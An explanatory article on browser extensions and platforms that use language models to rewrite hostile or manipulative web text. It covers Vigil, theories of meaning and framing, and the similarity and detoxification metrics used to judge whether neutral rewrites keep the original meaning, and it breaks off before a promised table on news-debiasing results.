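# Rewriting text on the page with language models: meaning, reversibility and the difference from removal

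## What does it mean for software to rewrite text on the page?

On-page rewriting, also called in-situ rewriting, means replacing text on a web page, while someone is viewing it, with a version written by a large language model. The aim is usually to make the page calmer, so the software looks for hostile or manipulative wording, replaces it with plainer wording, and often offers a button to restore the original. The layout, the author's name and the rest of the page stay the same.

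The technique combines two pieces of software, a language model and a browser extension. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which fragment of a word is likely to come next. Given a passage and an instruction to paraphrase it, the model produces a new passage one fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on the instruction, the original and the words already produced. It does not go through the original swapping synonyms. Unless a developer adds a checking step, nothing compares the result with the original. The same request can also give different results. Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, put identical questions about news articles to six leading models and got varying answers, even after asking for the setting that should minimise randomness.

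The effect of a rewrite depends heavily on the instruction. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had four models rewrite persuasive passages by human writers. One instruction was to paraphrase and keep the level of persuasion. Others were to make the persuasion subtler or stronger while keeping the content and meaning. The researchers then had models sort persuasive English texts from non-persuasive ones. Plain paraphrases were about as easy to detect as the originals (scores fell by 0.67% on average), but scores fell by about 20% for the subtler versions. So rewording a passage does not neutralise it, and a passage that sounds milder may still be pushing the reader. The models were small or are now dated (GPT-4.1 Mini was one), but the instruction probably matters for larger and newer models too.

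A browser extension is a small program that a person adds to a browser. When a page loads, the browser builds a tree of the page's elements and text in memory, called the Document Object Model (DOM), and displays the page from that tree. An extension can load its own scripts into the page. According to Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts*, these scripts can read the page through the DOM, change it, and pass information back to the rest of the extension. MDN's *Modify a web page*, a guide for extension developers, describes changing a page as one of the most common things extensions do.

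A rewriting tool copies a sentence from the page's document tree, sends it to a model on the same computer or a remote server, and replaces the sentence with the model's answer. The publisher's copy does not change, so other readers still see the original. But the new sentence appears in the publisher's typeface under the author's name. Unless the tool marks the change, the reader can't tell from the screen that the author didn't write it.

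### Manipulative text

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. A common starting point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses, is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Philosophers still debate whether all such influence counts, and rival accounts describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. People disagree even about simple cases, such as whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by quoting a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. The surgeon's choice is an example of framing, which means presenting the same facts in a way that favours one reading of them.

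A working definition of manipulative text on a web page is text whose wording or arrangement is meant to sway readers by means other than reasons and evidence. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on the writer's purpose, and software has access only to the words. Researchers who label such text face much the same problem. Fettach and De Bie solved this by having their annotators judge the cue a passage gives a reader, not the author's intention.

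Most computational work starts from a list of techniques. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020), a research competition on spotting propaganda, defined fourteen techniques and released 536 news articles in which annotators had marked nearly 9,000 examples. Researchers then pair each technique with the cognitive bias, or mental shortcut, that it seems to exploit.

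By far the most common technique in those articles was loaded language, meaning words with a strong emotional charge. The bias involved is the affect heuristic, the habit of substituting a quick feeling for a judgement. *COVID-19 pediatric vaccine authorization, FDA authority, and individual misperception of risk* quotes the psychologist Paul Slovic on how quickly the word "treasure" or "hate" brings up a feeling.

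An appeal to authority presents a claim as true simply because an expert or institution backs it. It exploits authority bias, a readiness to defer to credentials. In the training examples that Fettach and De Bie wrote, a "leading nutrition expert" who warns that a baby formula may be devastating counts as a trigger for the bias, but the same expert reporting the measured results of a named study does not, because the claim then rests on evidence as well as the credential.

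Repetition works through the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 of a standard deviation, which is small but robust. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022) report in *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* that the effect can last for months and can occur even when readers have knowledge that contradicts the claim. The effect is hard to address with a tool that rewrites one phrase at a time, because the problem is the repetition and each instance of the claim may look harmless on its own.

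The appeal to fear builds support for an idea by making people anxious about the alternative. Its nearest match among the biases is negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news of the same size. Public health campaigns use fear on purpose, so a tool that softened every frightening sentence would soften their messages too. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, though the only study that measured behaviour found no difference in vaccine uptake.

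The pairing of techniques with biases is a fairly loose hypothesis about readers. Fettach and De Bie took articles that other researchers had labelled by technique, labelled them by bias, and compared the two sets of labels on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Fear appeals and negativity bias scored 0.44, and the other five pairs scored between 0.05 and 0.24. Neither set of labels is based on measurements of how the articles affected readers, so a tool's claim that a phrase "triggers" a bias is a guess about a typical reader.

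### One sentence, two rewrites

Suppose a local blog carries this invented sentence:

> Only a fool would trust the reckless council, which gutted library funding by 4%.

"Reckless" and "gutted" are loaded language, and "gutted" fits badly with a cut of 4%. "Only a fool" puts pressure on anyone inclined to disagree. Underneath is a plain factual claim, that the council lowered library funding by 4%, which a reader could check against the budget. A model with an instruction to write a neutral version, one that keeps the facts and drops the loaded or hostile wording, might return either of these:

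> A. The council reduced library funding by 4%.
>
> B. The writer distrusts the council, which cut library funding by 4%.

Both rewrites keep the figure and say who made the cut. Rewrite A reads like a news agency report, and a reader who saw only A would not learn that the blogger had an opinion. Rewrite B keeps the distrust but turns it into a report about the blogger, in a voice the blogger never used, and like A it loses the charge of recklessness. It is hard to say whether that charge is hostile decoration or part of what the blogger was asserting. "Reckless" is an insult, but it is also a judgement that someone could defend with reasons, such as that the council perhaps made the cut without looking at what the libraries do. A neutral rewrite that drops the word may therefore drop part of the sentence's propositional content, which is what the sentence says is the case.

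### Vigil and its neighbours

The clearest example of such software is Vigil, a browser extension from Ghent University. Kang, Noels and De Bie (2026) describe it in *Vigil* as the first to detect and mitigate triggers of cognitive bias while a person browses. When a reader on X or a news site clicks to analyse what is on the screen, Vigil underlines suspect phrases and explains which bias each may exploit. If the reader then clicks "Rewrite", Vigil replaces the text with a language model's version, visibly marks the change, and turns the button into "Restore Original". An optional automatic mode covers each new post until its rewrite is ready. Kang and colleagues call the replacement text "neutralized but semantically equivalent". They measured how well Vigil detects triggers and how fast it runs, but not whether the rewrites are neutral or keep the original meaning.

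Other tools do not replace the text on the page. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes an extension that highlights fallacies and offers the reader questions and web searches. *UnBias-Plus* (2026) produces neutral rewrites and explains the bias it detects, but people use it through a separate web application or from their own code.

Vigil is a reader-side tool, meaning that the reader installs it and it changes only that reader's view. In platform-side rewriting, a social network, search engine or news app alters the text before sending it out. Every reader may then get the altered version, and nobody can return to the original unless the platform supplies it. *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026) proposes that restyling harmful comments could complement the moderation systems that now remove them.

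Software can run in a reader's own browser and still be under someone else's control. *Social-Annotate* (2026) presents a research extension that runs in a participant's browser and can replace the text of social media posts, including with a model's rewrite. The research team decides what changes and chooses between an "Aware" mode, which signals whether content is manipulated, and a "Blind" mode, which does not. In Blind mode, the participant is in much the same position as someone using a platform that rewrites text without notice.

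### What needs answering, and the missing benchmark

All software that rewrites text on the page raises three questions. Does the rewrite keep the meaning of the original? Can the reader restore the original text, and also undo the rewrite's effect on what they believe about the author and the subject? Is rewriting better than removing the text, or than milder measures such as hiding or labelling a post?

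To test whether a rewrite preserves meaning, researchers would want a benchmark, a shared set of test passages with an agreed way of scoring the rewrites. When Kang and colleagues published Vigil in April 2026, they knew of no benchmark that measured whether a rewrite preserves meaning while neutralising a bias trigger, and they listed one as future work. They also knew of no benchmark for detecting bias triggers.

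The detection benchmark now exists as BAIT, which Fettach and De Bie, also at Ghent, released in October 2026. It consists of 50 English news articles in which annotators marked nine kinds of trigger. Scores run from 0 to 1, and both missed triggers and false alarms lower them. Given ten worked examples, the six models scored 0.64 to 0.69 at naming the triggers in an article, close to the 0.745 two human annotators scored when compared with each other. At locating the passages responsible, the best model scored 0.22 and the humans 0.50. All six models flagged a plain report of a death toll as negativity bias. A rewriting tool has to find the right phrase before it can improve it, and one that reacts to grim vocabulary will edit sentences that had nothing wrong with them. BAIT contains no rewrites, so it cannot measure whether a rewrite is good.

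Two other works from 2026 do score rewrites. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) includes a test on sentences that break Wikipedia's neutrality rule. A language model judges whether the rewrite has fully fixed the specific fault and separately grades, from one to five, how well it preserves the content. A rewrite that is nearly identical to its source fails automatically, so a system can't score well by doing nothing. However, the test is used to compare methods of retrieving helpful material for a model, and its results depend on how reliable the judge is.

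Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, comes closer to what the Vigil team wanted. Liu had a model add slanted framing to 60 news articles through evaluative words, the choice of who appears as the actor, and the order of information. The facts stayed fixed, and the generator logged every edit it made to produce the 540 slanted versions. Other models then had to produce a faithful, minimally framed rewrite without seeing the original. Separate scores measure how many facts survive and how many of the logged edits the rewrite reverses, so success on one doesn't offset failure on the other.

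The models Liu tested did far better on facts than on framing. However, the benchmark covers framing that a machine added to news, not the appeals to authority or repeated claims that Vigil is built to catch in real-world text. As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to score rewrites of passages with marked bias triggers on whether they remove the trigger and keep the meaning. The parts for one already exist, since BAIT has the marked passages and Liu has the paired scores.

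## What counts as keeping the meaning, and how is it measured?

Whether a rewrite keeps the meaning of the original depends on how much of the original counts as meaning. The invented blogger's sentence from earlier, "Only a fool would trust the reckless council, which gutted library funding by 4%," has at least five layers of meaning. Its propositional content is what it states, and its implications are what a reader can fairly infer beyond that. Attitude is how the writer feels about the subject, and connotation is the associations that the words carry. Emphasis is what the word order and grammar put in the foreground.

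| Layer | Original | Rewrite A: "The council reduced library funding by 4%." | Rewrite B: "The writer distrusts the council, which cut library funding by 4%." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional content | The council lowered library funding by 4%, and arguably it is reckless | Keeps the cut, loses the recklessness | Keeps the cut, loses the recklessness, adds a claim about the writer |
| Implication | The cut is a reason not to trust the council | Lost | Mostly kept, because the distrust and the cut still stand side by side |
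| Attitude | Contempt for the council, scorn for anyone who trusts it | Lost | Becomes a report of distrust, without the scorn |
| Connotation | "Gutted" suggests violence and ruin | Lost | Lost |
| Emphasis | Trust comes first and the cut sits in a subordinate clause | The cut becomes the whole point | Kept |

B keeps more of the layers, but A is probably what most people want when they ask for a neutral version. A also changes the subject from trust to a budget, which is easy to miss because the sentence is entirely true.

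### Tone as a part of meaning

In the 1890s the German logician Gottlob Frege separated the thought that a sentence expresses from what he called its colouring. Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, quotes the standard example. In Frege's view, "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought, although "cur" insults the dog. Frege similarly thought that "but" makes the same claim as "and" but adds a hint that what follows is unexpected.

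If Frege is right, a model that changes "gutted" to "cut" alters the sentence's colouring but not the thought it expresses. Kang and colleagues roughly rely on this when they call Vigil's rewrites semantically equivalent. But Frege described colouring as a third component of many sentences, besides the thought and the act of asserting it, and said the assertion does not cover it.

The philosopher Michael Dummett took Frege to be explaining colouring by the private mental images that words call up. Sander argues that this is a misreading, and that a shared convention makes "cur" an insult. If English speakers do share that convention, people can check whether a rewrite has lost the insult, whereas nobody could test whether it had kept a private image.

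Sander also raises a difficulty for the idea that "dog" and "cur" express the same thought. Someone can believe that dogs are adorable without believing that curs are, so swapping the words can turn a true report of a belief into a false one. Web pages often report what people say and believe. If a news story says that the mayor accused the council of gutting the libraries, a tool that changes "gutting" to "trimming" misreports the mayor, even if the story's facts about the budget are still correct.

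Some expressive words can be deleted without changing the claim, such as "damn" in "the damn council". The linguist Christopher Potts built a formal theory around words like this, but Sander points out that it doesn't accommodate "cur", which describes an animal and expresses contempt at the same time. "Gutted" also both describes something and expresses an attitude, so a model can't simply delete it and has to find a neutral counterpart, which may not exist.

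Slurs are harder still. On one account, a slur picks out the same group as a neutral name and adds contempt, as "cur" does for "dog", so a rewrite with the neutral name is faithful. On a rival account, the contempt is part of what the speaker asserts, which makes the sentence false as well as offensive. The same rewrite then replaces a false claim with a different one that may be true.

"Reckless" is a judgement as well as an insult, so most ways of separating colouring from meaning would not count it as colouring. It is unclear whether even "gutted" is only colouring. If it means "damaged severely", it is a false description of a 4% cut, and replacing it with "cut" corrects the blogger's claim instead of paraphrasing it. A tool meant to change only the tone has to make this kind of decision for every loaded word.

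### What a choice of frame gives away

The same problem arises without any insulting words. People rate beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat", and they give more money to a research team when they hear its success rate instead of its failure rate. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman saw such results as violations of a basic rule of rational choice, that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same decision. If they were right, a tool that replaced one description with an equivalent one would lose nothing and might protect the reader from a mistake.

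Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that logically equivalent frames can convey different information. Two frames are logically equivalent when each follows from the other, but they are information equivalent only when a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. In a reference entry, *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie use the research team to explain the difference. Speakers tend to mention whatever stands out to them, so they more often talk about a team's successes when they find it impressive and its failures when they find it incompetent, even if the record is the same. A listener who hears about successes can therefore reasonably infer that the speaker was impressed, which the listener could not learn from the percentage alone.

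Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that "75% lean" can suggest that ground beef is usually less lean than that, and "25% fat" that it is usually less fatty. There is some dispute about how to classify this extra information. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, uses it to examine the border between what a sentence means and what hearers infer from its use. *On glasses half full or half empty* explains it through presuppositions and default implicatures, which are conclusions hearers draw unless something in the context stops them. For a rewriting tool, the classification matters less than the fact that changing the frame changes the information.

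Sher and McKenzie make the argument for frames that describe one attribute of one thing. They leave open whether it covers Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, where people prefer a sure option if they hear that 200 of 600 people "will be saved" but a gamble if they hear that 400 "will die". The argument also depends on speakers choosing frames more or less naturally. If a butcher labels all beef by its lean percentage, buyers can infer from that choice that he wants to sell beef, but they can't infer anything about the beef itself.

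Still, that wish is also worth knowing about. When the surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate, a tool could write instead that 90% of patients survive and 10% die. This is balanced and adds no fact that the patient couldn't have worked out, but the patient no longer learns which figure the surgeon chose to stress.

### Neutral or faithful

These arguments create a dilemma for on-page rewriting. If contempt, connotation and the choice of frame are part of a sentence's meaning, no rewrite of a loaded sentence can be both fully faithful and fully neutral, because neutrality requires removing them. If they are not part of its meaning, a neutral rewrite can be faithful, but only because this definition of "meaning" leaves out what the writer may have cared about most.

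Rewrite B keeps the writer's attitude only by reporting it, which is different from expressing it. Readers of "reckless council" might argue about whether the council is reckless, but nobody is likely to contest "The writer distrusts the council", because it is a fact about a blogger's state of mind.

Research on detoxification, the task of rewriting offensive text as inoffensive text with the same meaning, illustrates how much the results depend on how meaning is defined. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes 600 French comments that an experienced annotator rewrote by hand. A language model then graded how well each rewrite preserved the content: 10.8% had the same content, 61.6% had a slight change in tone, 24.3% had less emotional intensity, and 3.3% had lost content in part or in whole. About 11% of the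 rewrites were therefore faithful if tone and emotional intensity count as meaning, and about 97% were if they don't. The grades come from one model, but the size of that gap has more to do with the definition of meaning than with the choice of grader.

Those comments were also the ones that could be detoxified. Before the annotator started, another model had filtered out sentences it considered impossible to detoxify, including about half of the most toxic sentences from the larger of the two sources. For the Japanese data, an annotator considered 3,488 sentences and rewrote 600. Most of the others had no non-toxic content to keep. The competition's rules, in PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025), restrict the task to rude wording with some neutral content underneath, and exclude sarcasm, passive aggression and direct hatred of a group. Good scores on this task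 therefore apply to sentences that have a neutral version, but a browser tool has to handle whatever is on the page.

The best reply to the dilemma is to state in advance which layers of meaning must stay fixed, instead of promising to preserve meaning in general. A developer might require a rewrite to keep who did what, every number, every negation, how certain the writer is, who said what, and whether the writer approves, but let it drop insults and connotations. Rewrite B passes under that rule, and rewrite A fails because it no longer shows the blogger's disapproval. Both pass under a looser rule that fixes only the budget facts.

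This makes the claim testable and lets readers know what they are giving up. It doesn't settle who should choose the layers, and the blogger might well choose differently from the reader. Someone still has to decide how to treat words like "reckless". But a tool could keep the facts and the writer's stance while dropping the insults, which it could not do if it had to produce a version that was both neutral and equivalent.

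### Similarity scores

The usual automatic measure in detoxification research is cosine similarity. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the measure compares the directions in which the two lists point:

> cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

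A crude version that only counts words shows the arithmetic. "The council cut library funding by 4%" has seven different words, so its vector has length √7. "The council did not cut library funding by 4%" has nine, so its vector has length 3. The sentences share seven words, so their similarity is 7 / (√7 × 3), or 0.88. A fair paraphrase of the first sentence, "Councillors reduced the library budget by 4%", also has seven words but shares only four with it, so the similarity is 4/7, or 0.57, much lower than the contradiction's 0.88.

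Modern embeddings are much better than word counts. They place "cut" near "reduced", so the paraphrase would score far higher. Negation is often still a problem, because a sentence and its denial share a topic and nearly all their words. Nobody can tell from a single score which layer changed. A fall from 1.00 to 0.80 might mean that an insult was removed or that a figure is now wrong, which is one reason people's rankings of the same rewrites can differ from rankings by cosine score.

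A developer also needs a cut-off to pass or fail a rewrite. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built ParaDeHate, a set of 8,276 hateful posts with rewrites by GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. The same model answers yes or no to whether each rewrite keeps the meaning. While testing this procedure on an earlier collection of rude comments, they checked the model's answers against cosine similarity. After inspecting a subsample of pairs, they counted two texts as meaning the same if their similarity was above 0.70.

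The model's answers and the cut-off agreed only moderately, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither is a human judgement, so the figure doesn't show which was right when they differed. The meaning check may also have had little effect on the final dataset. Yuan and colleagues started with 11,905 hateful posts, the model failed to rewrite 4,103 of them, and a different prompt recovered 474. That leaves 8,276, exactly the size of the final dataset, so the check rejected no rewrites unless the failures include ones it had rejected.

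A cut-off is also meaningful only for the embedding it is used with. Dementieva and colleagues used four methods to measure the similarity between two annotators' separate corrections of the same 100 Hebrew rewrites. Two language-model embeddings gave averages of 0.94 and 0.89, while two older methods based on word and phrase counts gave 0.69 and 0.65. With a cut-off of 0.70, the average score would pass under both embeddings and fail under both older methods, although the texts were the same.

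Even a clear difference in scores can be hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on rewrites of rude comments, one on rewrites by humans and the other on rewrites by GPT-4o mini. The first copy's output scored 0.85 on cosine similarity to the original comments, and the second's scored 0.70. The second copy may have learned to lose content, or it may have learned to reword more freely, which would not be a fault.

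### Checking claims one at a time

Two other methods compare claims instead of overall resemblance. One is two-way entailment. A text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second, and two texts match in propositional content if each entails the other. Unlike measures of resemblance, this test can in principle detect negation, since a sentence never entails its own denial.

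The direction in which the test fails shows whether a rewrite has lost or added meaning. The blogger's sentence entails rewrite A, because anyone who accepts the whole sentence accepts that the council cut funding by 4%. Rewrite A does not entail the blogger's sentence, so it has lost some of the meaning. With rewrite B, entailment arguably fails in both directions, because B also adds a claim about the writer that the original expressed without stating.

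However, the method does not detect changes in framing. "75% lean" and "25% fat" entail each other, given that the beef is all either lean or fat, and so do the surgeon's two statistics. A rewrite that switched between them would be scored as fully preserving the meaning. In practice, the method also relies on a trained model to identify entailment, and the model makes mistakes.

An atomic fact check breaks the original into its smallest separate claims and looks for each one in the rewrite. The blogger's sentence might yield four: the council cut library funding, the cut was 4%, the council is reckless, and only fools trust it. Rewrite A keeps only the first two, so it scores 50%. If the checker excludes the last two as opinion, A scores 100%. Choosing which claims to list therefore involves the same decision about layers. A thorough check also looks for each of the rewrite's claims in the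 original, to catch anything the model made up.

This kind of check is most useful for catching wrong numbers, lost qualifications and swapped names. It can't show that a text has become neutral, so Liu's benchmark also reports an intervention reversal rate, which is the share of slanting edits that a rewrite undoes.

### Asking people, and asking models

An alternative is to show people both texts and ask whether they mean the same thing. Most detoxification researchers treat the answers as the standard that automatic measures should match. But the answers depend on how raters interpret the question, and a yes or no alone doesn't show how they interpreted it.

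A model can judge instead, usually with a few examples of the judgements the researchers want. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) print theirs in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*. In one pair, a question asking someone why they behave like an "asshole" is softened to why they "act so bad", and the approved answer is that the meaning is the same. In another, a political party that is "a gang of idiots" becomes people who "just dont know their stuff", and the approved answer is that the meaning differs.

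Both answers are defensible, but a reasonable person could reverse either. Together, the examples amount to an unwritten rule that softening an insult is fine up to a point. A model judge that follows this rule perfectly will measure meaning as the rule defines it, so a developer who wanted to preserve the writer's contempt would need different examples.

### The joint score J

A good rewrite has to do several things at once, so detoxification researchers combine three measures into a joint score, J:

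> J = (1/n) × Σ STA(yᵢ) × SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) × FL(yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an original text, yᵢ is its rewrite, and n is the number of texts. STA, or style accuracy, is the probability that the rewrite is inoffensive, according to a toxicity classifier. SIM is the cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite. FL is fluency. All three run from 0 to 1.

In the version from the 2024 competition, FL was ChrF, a stand-in for fluency that counts how many short runs of characters the rewrite shares with a human-written version. A natural sentence scores badly if it uses different words from the human version. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), which used the same formula, calls ChrF a coarse approximation of fluency and warns that it may lower J.

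Suppose a system rewrites three comments, with these invented scores:

| Rewrite | STA | SIM | FL | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and accurate | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.513 |
| Polite but misses the point | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.270 |
| Copy of the rude original | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.035 |

The products add up to 0.818, and dividing by three gives a J of 0.27. Multiplying each text's scores before averaging is sensible. The copy has perfect similarity but adds almost nothing to J, because its politeness score is close to zero.

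The drawback is that J doesn't show what went wrong. A system that scored 0.65 on every measure for every comment would also get 0.27, since 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 is about 0.27, but it would never produce an excellent rewrite, while the other system does so a third of the time. Anyone choosing a model for a browser tool would want to be able to tell the two apart, and would probably care more about the worst rewrites than about the average.

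The 2025 competition revised all three parts to make more use of the human versions. A rewrite that the classifier finds more toxic than the original now scores zero for style, and one at least as inoffensive as the human version scores one. Similarity became a weighted sum:

> SIM = w₁ × cos(original, rewrite) + w₂ × cos(rewrite, human version)

The two weights add up to 1, and Protasov and colleagues set them at 0.4 and 0.6 in their own tests. If a rewrite scores 0.70 against the original and 0.95 against the human version, the result is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.85. A rewrite can therefore differ somewhat from the original and still score well if it is close to the human version. The organisers replaced ChrF with XCOMET as the measure of fluency. XCOMET is a model built to grade machine translations, and it takes the original, the rewrite and the human version as input.

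### How well the measures match human judgement

Protasov and colleagues tested old and new measures against people's ratings in nine languages: Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. The data came from the 2024 competition and covered 100 toxic sentences per language, 20 rewriting systems and 16,600 pairs of originals and rewrites. Native speakers had rated each rewrite for fluency, judged whether it kept the meaning (yes or no), and picked the more toxic text in each pair. The researchers calculated each measure's rank correlation with these ratings, which is 1 when the measure and the people put the rewrites in the same order and 0 when there is no relationship.

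| Quality | Measure | Correlation with native speakers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | ChrF | Near zero in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian |
| Fluency | XCOMET and related models | Positive, from weak in German and Hindi to moderate in Amharic and Russian |
| Meaning | Cosine, original to rewrite | Highest in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi |
| Meaning | XCOMET | Strong and consistent across all nine |
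| Meaning | ChrF | Competitive in Arabic, German and Ukrainian |
| Toxicity | Classifier score for the rewrite alone | Highest in English only |
| Toxicity | Classifier scores for original, rewrite and human version | Highest in the other eight |
| Joint | J as in 2024 | Lowest in all nine |
| Joint | Revised J | Highest in Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Russian |
| Joint | XCOMET times the revised toxicity score | Highest in Chinese, English, Spanish and Ukrainian |

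The 2024 formula performed poorly, so older rankings of detoxification systems deserve some suspicion. *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* (2022) had already found that automatic scores correlated only weakly with human scores and tended to be less reliable for better systems. This is a concern because language models have improved so much since then.

The success of plain cosine similarity surprised the researchers, who had expected the weighted version to win. They suggest that raters may favour rewrites that stay close to the original wording, and may mark down a freer paraphrase that means the same. If so, cosine similarity does well partly because it shares this weakness with the raters. That could also explain ChrF's respectable result, since shared characters are a fair guide to meaning when a rewrite changes only a word or two. Protasov and colleagues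 still recommend XCOMET for measuring meaning, because it performed well across all the languages.

On meaning, the weighted cosine measure beat all six off-the-shelf model judges in six of the nine languages. On toxicity, the revised classifier came out ahead only in Chinese. A small Llama model trained on human ratings was at or near the top for meaning in every language except Spanish and Ukrainian. The off-the-shelf judges included GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now well behind the best models, so a current judge might do better. The rankings also depend on the data. The revised classifier beat the model judges on toxicity in an older set of Russian comments but lost to them on Russian in the main test.

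For fluency, Dementieva and colleagues report that every off-the-shelf judge had a correlation below 0.35, and they ruled all of them out for that job. The correlations may be low partly because the rewrites varied little in fluency. In the ratings they had for training judges, 11,295 of 12,279 rewrites counted as fluent, and any measure will have difficulty ranking texts that people consider equally good.

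The results of the 2025 competition show that such scores can mislead when read on their own. A Llama judge trained on human ratings gave the human-written rewrites an average of 0.82 across the nine languages. PAN also entered a baseline that returned the toxic text unchanged, and it averaged 0.43. A copy keeps all the meaning, and a rewrite exactly as toxic as its source gets half marks in the human ratings used to train the judge, which probably accounts for most of that score. In English, the best systems scored 0.89 and the human rewrites 0.85, but a score above the human one doesn't mean that a system writes better than people do.

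XCOMET as these researchers used it, the weighted similarity score and the revised toxicity score all need a rewrite written by a person, which doesn't exist for a post that a reader has just opened. While the page loads, a browser tool can therefore compare its rewrite only with the original, using plain cosine similarity, an entailment model, a fact check or a model judge. The reference-based measures are still useful beforehand, when a developer is choosing a model and can pay people to rewrite a few hundred test passages.

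## What do language models keep and lose when they neutralise a text?

Language models that neutralise a text usually keep its topic and main events. They preserve quotations, the writer's voice, and qualifiers such as "may" or "roughly" much less reliably, and they sometimes add things the writer never said. These losses tend to grow as the model neutralises more, so a rewrite may score high on fidelity only because it kept the loaded wording.

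Most of the evidence comes from news articles and Wikipedia, and many of the models tested are small or dated. No published study appears to grade neutral rewrites by the strongest models of late 2026. Better models will probably make fewer outright mistakes, but the choice between keeping a writer's contempt and removing it will remain.

### Crime news and three prompts

Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing the Narrative*, ran one of the closest tests to on-page rewriting, and they suggest building their method into a browser extension. They collected over 30,000 crime articles published between 2013 and 2023 by five American outlets, ranging from The Daily Beast to Fox News. GPT-4o mini then rewrote paragraphs that showed racial bias. Five people rated how similar each rewrite was to its original, from −2 to 2.

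The researchers tried three prompts, and in each they asked the model to keep the events, context and verified facts while removing racial bias and emotional language that reinforces stereotypes.

| Prompt | Extra instructions | Human similarity rating | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Paraphrase biased quotations and headlines | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Also avoid references to race, religion and biased motives | 0.64 | 0.80 |

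The human ratings are about two-thirds of the way up the scale, so people thought the rewrites were fairly similar to the originals but far from equivalent. A developer who chose a prompt by cosine similarity alone would pick Prompt 1, which the human raters scored lowest. However, the human averages differ by only 0.08 on a scale four points wide, so that ranking may be noise.

### Lost quotations

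Neither measure shows much about what prompts 2 and 3 do to quotations. Kuo and colleagues had the model replace biased quotations with paraphrases that leave out the offensive language, because changing words inside the quotation marks would misquote the speaker. They assume that people who use such a tool are sensitive to biased language, whoever it comes from.

A neutral paraphrase can keep the fact that someone spoke, but it replaces the evidence, their exact words, with a description. Suppose a crime story quotes the slurs a man shouted at a Muslim family before he attacked them. Someone who reads only the paraphrase can't judge those words directly and has to trust the model's summary.

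Prompt 3 removes even more than prompt 2. For someone who shares a hostile article, the sample wording in prompt 2 is "anti-Muslim content", which at least names the target, while in prompt 3 it is "inflammatory content". In prompt 3, the recommended replacement for racial slurs against a named group is "inappropriate comments", and the model is supposed to focus on actions instead of motives when the motive involves bias. Under these rules, the story about the family could become a report of an assault that followed some inappropriate comments. The reader would not learn that it may have been a hate crime, which is arguably the most important fact in the story. The model can't follow these rules and also follow prompt 3's instruction to maintain all factual information.

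Quotations were also a problem in another test. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) told a model to rewrite political articles to sound positive, negative or neutral without changing any facts. A misinformation expert compared ten rewrites of each kind with their originals and found no changed facts in the neutral ones. The negative rewrites did worst, with changed facts in three of the ten, mostly because the model had altered quotations to make the tone negative.

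The neutral result is encouraging, but ten articles is a very small sample. A model that changed a fact in one in four articles would still change no facts in a sample of ten about 6% of the time. The expert also checked only for changed facts, so a lost opinion would not have counted as an error.

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes a similar check on entertainment articles rewritten in a harder news style. Nine of the ten sampled rewrites kept the key facts well enough for the researchers' purposes. The tenth, a fashion commentary with few checkable facts to begin with, was a partial case. Opinion pieces could raise the same difficulty, since they may consist mostly of the writer's judgement.

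A tool could protect quotations fairly easily by using ordinary code, rather than a model, to check that the quoted words appear exactly in the rewrite.

### What editors thought of earlier models

News editors judged rewrites by an earlier generation of chatbots harshly. Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to rewrite 50 biased sentences from American news articles so that they were unbiased but kept their meaning (*Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*, 2024). For comparison, they trained T5, an older and smaller model, on corrections by Wikipedia editors. Two experienced news editors graded the results on a three-point scale. The table shows how often each model received the top grade.

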